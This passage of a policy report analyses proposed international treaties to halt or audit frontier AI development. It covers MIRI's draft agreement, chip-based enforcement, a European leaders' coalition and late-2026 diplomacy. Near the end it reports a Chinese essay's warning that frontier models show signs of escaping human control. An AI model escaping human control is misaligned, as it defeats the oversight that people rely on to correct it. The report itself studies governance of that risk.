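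In *Racing to Ruin*, firms that stop can never restart. If everyone sees immediately when a firm stops, and all know the others are rational, development halts at a predictable limit. Fudenberg and Koh explain that this upper limit applies to any number of firms, because each firm that stops knows the rest will see it and respond. If news of a stop travels too slowly, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. If firms also have too little trust in one another's rationality, it is the only equilibrium.

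## Who would have to join under proposed AI agreements

The models in the last section treat states as identical, but a real treaty has to include particular states. Two draft treaties on advanced AI depend on the United States and China joining, but European governments have begun to assemble a coalition without either country.

### A halt led by the United States and China

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, published a draft treaty with commentary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would halt the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades. It bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. It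 also restricts research, because better algorithms would let smaller runs produce equally capable systems. Members must move AI chips into monitored facilities if they are part of a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The drafters estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The two countries therefore have to join at the start and bring in or hold back everyone else.

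The two governments would also run the agreement. At first they would be the only members of its Executive Council, and each would have a veto. Council members would pay the regular budget, which would save other countries money, but the Council could amend the treaty for all members without asking the rest.

The articles on governance, revision and duration contain no participation threshold. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, the treaty could therefore enter into force only with the consent of every state that negotiated it. That would suit the plan if only the United States and China had negotiated the text, but if fifty countries had, any of them could block it. A clause requiring consent only from the two founders and the main chip suppliers would avoid this, although it would also give each supplier a veto.

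Taiwan and the Netherlands matter because the Taiwanese company TSMC produces about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that etch the processors' smallest circuits. The Netherlands could simply sign, but Taiwan's diplomatic status makes that difficult, so the drafters suggest copying its arrangement for nuclear materials. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by its principles, and it admits international inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

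### What members get and what outsiders lose

The draft treats members and outsiders very differently.

| | Member | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Buying AI chips | Presumed approved, with tracking | Presumed denied |
| Buying chip-making equipment for AI chips | Needs the Council's unanimous approval | Presumed denied |
| Buying other advanced chips | Unrestricted | Only with authorization |
| Renting monitored chips in member countries | Allowed | Allowed, but members could ban it |

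The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes other rewards for joining, including access to the coalition's computers for socially beneficial uses, and technical help and cost sharing for poorer countries. Members would also refuse to import AI services from non-members. If these measures fail, members could turn to sanctions and visa bans.

As a last resort, the draft lets a member use force against anyone, inside or outside the treaty, who is trying to build superintelligence. It lists cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on computing facilities. Members promise not to retaliate against such actions if they are necessary and proportionate. Outsiders have made no such promise, so Barrett's objection to Nordhaus's ban on retaliation applies here with higher stakes.

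A member that wants to leave must also give twelve months' notice and, before it goes, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. In the theory, losses from leaving can hold a larger coalition together, but imposing this loss depends on the cooperation of a government that has already decided to leave. The drafters acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and that sanctions did not stop its weapons programme. They mention stronger options that would not need the departing member's help, such as switches that let the United States and China disable each other's chips, or chips that stop working unless several members keep renewing their licences.

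Whether these penalties are believable depends on the target. A small country that buys all its chips abroad has a lot to lose and little means of hitting back. Either founder, by contrast, could block an inspection on its own territory, because inspecting a suspected site needs the Council's unanimous approval. It could also block a finding that it had broken the treaty. The draft partly makes up for this by having each founder run its own verification and letting any member act without the Council's prior approval. But a threat by one nuclear power to bomb another's data centres is hard to believe, because carrying it out could start a war.

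So the founders would stay in mainly because they share a belief that a race would harm them both. *The Coalition* (2025), by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, makes this argument and compares the agreement to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the one between the Western Allies and the Soviet Union, or the truce in which Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. The essay describes a plausible starting point in which one of the two governments is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the other has enough doubt to hesitate.

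The comparison shows that rivals can cooperate against a serious threat, but not how often they do, because it includes only alliances that formed. Those allies also faced a visible enemy. With AI, the danger could come from a member's own laboratories, and a government unsure of the danger might prefer to keep working in secret. The essay concedes that the threat is less clear than an invasion and does not come from a hostile state, but expects it to become clearer with time.

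### Why some countries could stay out

The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that even a ban that fails if anyone breaks it does not need every country to join, because a country without large numbers of advanced chips cannot train a frontier system in a reasonable time. If the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies, no outsider could make state-of-the-art chips. Chips that outsiders already owned would gradually wear out or become obsolete. The countries that have to join are therefore those that hold many chips and those that make them.

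The team also describes how outsiders could still undermine the agreement. Members have to watch them, which is most expensive at the start, when there are many outsiders and few members to share the work. Suppose fifty countries could host a secret project and watching each outsider costs 1 a year. Two members would pay 24 each, 25 members would pay 1 each, and 40 members would pay 0.25 each. Small countries would therefore benefit from waiting to join. MIRI answers that the United States and China would bear most of the early cost, which is easier for them because they already have large intelligence services.

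Researchers could move to a country outside the treaty even if chips could not. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and cite a common belief that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. A few of them could greatly strengthen an outside country's programme. A member might also move forbidden research abroad and deny any connection with it. The draft therefore forbids members and their citizens to assist banned research anywhere, protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum. The drafters also propose paying for former AI developers to move into safer research, which would make them more expensive to recruit.

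Firms outside the treaty avoid its costs and can undercut firms inside it, so both have reason to lobby against joining. Import bans on outsiders' AI services are partly meant to remove this advantage.

The hardest problem is algorithmic progress, because it weakens the coalition's main source of power. The draft cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. The next table applies that rate to the draft's figures for how long a cluster takes to perform 10²⁴ operations.

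| Cluster, in H100 chips | Time to reach the limit | Time for an equally capable system after four years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.5 hours |
| 100 | 117 days | 1.4 days |
| 16 | 2 years | 9 days |

A cluster small enough to escape monitoring would thus become 81 times as useful in four years. Outsiders would probably progress more slowly, since the estimate comes from a period when researchers everywhere had access to plenty of chips. The team thinks that a state with little computing power would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage. If such a state succeeded, countries that were once safe to leave out would have to join.

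In the 2026 version of the draft, MIRI accepts that the agreement would mean giving up the American lead in AI and some benefits of more capable systems, would impose losses on industry and financial markets, and would risk leaking secrets to inspectors. MIRI also does not treat success as certain, noting that leaders who suspected a hidden project might consider abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

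### A pause only if auditors find danger

A less demanding treaty would let development continue under supervision. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose auditing any model trained with more than a set amount of computing, along with its developer's security and management. An international network of government safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if the risk became unacceptable. The Existential Risk Observatory, where two of the three authors work, says the treaty would have to include the United States and China to be effective.

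The treaty's compute threshold determines which AI models the rules cover, and so how much members must do. It is separate from a participation threshold. In the international proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, regulation begins at between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ for its category of models with systemic risk, and a 2023 American executive order used 10²⁶ for reporting. A low compute threshold covers many more developers, so more governments have something to lose by joining.

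The conditional pause makes it easier for a government that doubts the danger to join. Suppose a country would lose 6 from a pause, and its government thinks there is a one in ten chance that auditors will ever order one. Its expected loss from joining is 0.6, compared with 6 for an immediate halt. The treaty would therefore get more members at first. But if the auditors did order a pause, the country would face the full loss of 6 and have a strong reason to leave.

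Governments would also argue about whether the auditors were right. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers do not yet know how to design tests that are valid, reliable and comprehensive. They cite the British AI Security Institute's view that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Righetti, a researcher they also cite, argues that a model that lacks a dangerous ability in testing is probably safe in that respect, but one that shows the ability is not necessarily dangerous. A model that can answer biology questions, for example, may not be able to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti recommends tests whose results would convince policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make one.

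The choice of auditors also affects who would join. Scholefield and colleagues list the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada as having a safety institute or something similar in early 2025. China is not on the list. Its government would be unlikely to let a network of mostly American allies decide when Chinese companies must stop, so it would need a real share in running the network.

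Some of the proposals in the review go further and reserve the most powerful permitted systems for a joint international laboratory. One, by Tolga Bilge, would reserve systems above 10²³ operations for the laboratory and ban all development above 2.5 × 10²⁵. If members shared the laboratory's output, that would also reward countries for joining, and no member would have to fear that another would take all the gains.

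### A coalition that starts in Europe

On 21 September 2026, the presidents and prime ministers of a group of mostly Western countries called for mandatory testing of frontier AI models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) warns of serious risks to safety and security if governments do not manage the technology properly. According to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), 21 countries and the European Commission support the call.

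The coalition grew through personal contacts. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who agreed within ten minutes, according to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026). Joining was easy partly because a joint call is not binding, and partly because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so these governments could agree to restrict frontier AI without giving up much themselves.

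Such a coalition can still put pressure on developers abroad. If its members required testing before a company could sell AI services in their markets, the rule would work like MARPOL's port rules. An American company could comply whether or not its government joined, and it would lose customers if it refused. The rule's effect would depend on the size of the members' combined market, as with the founders of a climate club. It would have less effect on systems that companies used internally or governments built for their own purposes.

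The coalition also includes the Netherlands, home of the chip-equipment maker ASML. But American, Taiwanese and Korean companies make the chips that European countries use, so refusing to sell those companies equipment would soon hurt Europe as well.

### Can chips do the work of tariffs?

Chips suit a club because suppliers can refuse to sell them to outsiders. Scholefield and colleagues quote a description of computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", which ideas and algorithms are not. A few companies also dominate each step of production. The companies that design the chips are mostly American, TSMC makes most of the processors, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply most of the specialized memory.

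Every step in making the best chips is necessary, so a coalition can prevent outsiders from making them by controlling every supplier at just one step. For the etching machines, that means one company in one country. Controlling finished chips is harder, since any buyer can resell them. The MIRI agreement estimates that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China despite American export controls. Even the lower figure would be enough for a hundred clusters of 1,000 chips.

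A chip ban can be useful even if the targeted country never joins the agreement, because it limits what that country can build, whereas a climate club's tariff does little about the emissions of a country that stays out. A chip ban can therefore reduce the number of states able to develop frontier AI as well as penalize those that don't join.

But a chip ban costs its members more than a modest tariff, which can even leave them better off. Refusing to sell 100,000 H100s at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each would have meant giving up around $3 billion in sales. When chips are scarce, suppliers can sell them to members instead, so the loss is small. Under a halt like MIRI's, however, members would no longer need chips for their own frontier training, so suppliers would lose more by refusing to sell to outsiders. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would bear much of that loss, and they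 have no leading AI developers of their own to protect from a race, so the other members might have to compensate them.

Chip bans also differ from tariffs in when they take effect and how long they last. A tariff hurts a country immediately and for as long as members maintain it. A country that loses access to new chips can use its existing ones for a few years. During that time it has a strong incentive to build substitutes, and if it succeeds, the ban permanently stops working as a penalty. The MIRI team reports that China is trying to reproduce each step of the supply chain, though slowly. A chip ban is therefore most effective when China is a member. If China stays out, it is the outsider best able to develop substitutes, and the ban may speed up that work, which would help other outsiders avoid the penalty too.

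The reward for joining has a similar weakness. Members get chips that they can use only under supervision, which is attractive to a country that wants AI for its hospitals and businesses, but not to one that wants to win the race. The reward could sway governments that are nearly indifferent between joining and staying out, such as the sceptics in the earlier catastrophe example, whom a small payment could keep in the coalition. A government that expected to gain 50 by winning would need a far larger reward or penalty.

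### The diplomacy of late 2026

Governments have so far agreed on much less. On 9 November 2026, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries as signatories (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain), along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out one company, Sakana AI. The extra countries may have signed later, since the declaration remains open to new signatories (Anadolu Ajansı, *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*).

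The signatories promise to develop common methods of evaluating frontier models and to share warnings of serious incidents. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down their models, and to supporting independent evaluation where this is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The text has no participation threshold, no limit on what anyone may develop and no penalty for outsiders. Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA criticized it for lacking effective means of enforcement.

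Companies can sign the declaration even when their governments are reluctant to. Several leading American developers signed, although the United States did not. Google, Meta and China did not sign, so a company that holds back a model under the declaration has no assurance that its main competitors will do the same.

Two other efforts would include more countries. In one, Al Jazeera reported, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on 23 November for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. His call sets a deadline but creates no obligations, so any participation threshold or penalty would have to be negotiated.

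Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office has since named the plan the Manchester Compact. It is meant to cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. None of these would penalise countries that stay out, and the announcement sets no minimum number of participants. The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so either could weaken or block the text.

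The American position is the larger obstacle for now, at least by other leaders' accounts. They told Zeff and colleagues that the United States was reluctant to address the risks of a technology that drives its stock market and economic growth. Støre had the impression that the American president cared only about beating China. But the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris meeting, so the administration has not refused to discuss the subject.

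Warnings about AI in official Chinese writing have grown stronger. In November, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human control and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The same month, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of AI systems. A government that takes the danger seriously has more reason to consider a treaty, although the essay is not an offer to sign one and domestic rules do not commit China to restraint if the United States keeps going.

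MIRI's plan for reaching its agreement in stages begins with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese heads of state. They would renounce certain uses of AI, including being the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Later they would exchange confidential information about their most important systems and notify each other before large training runs, and only then negotiate limits. The Paris Call includes some of the same measures, such as sharing information about incidents, but it does not include the United States or China, on which MIRI's plan depends.
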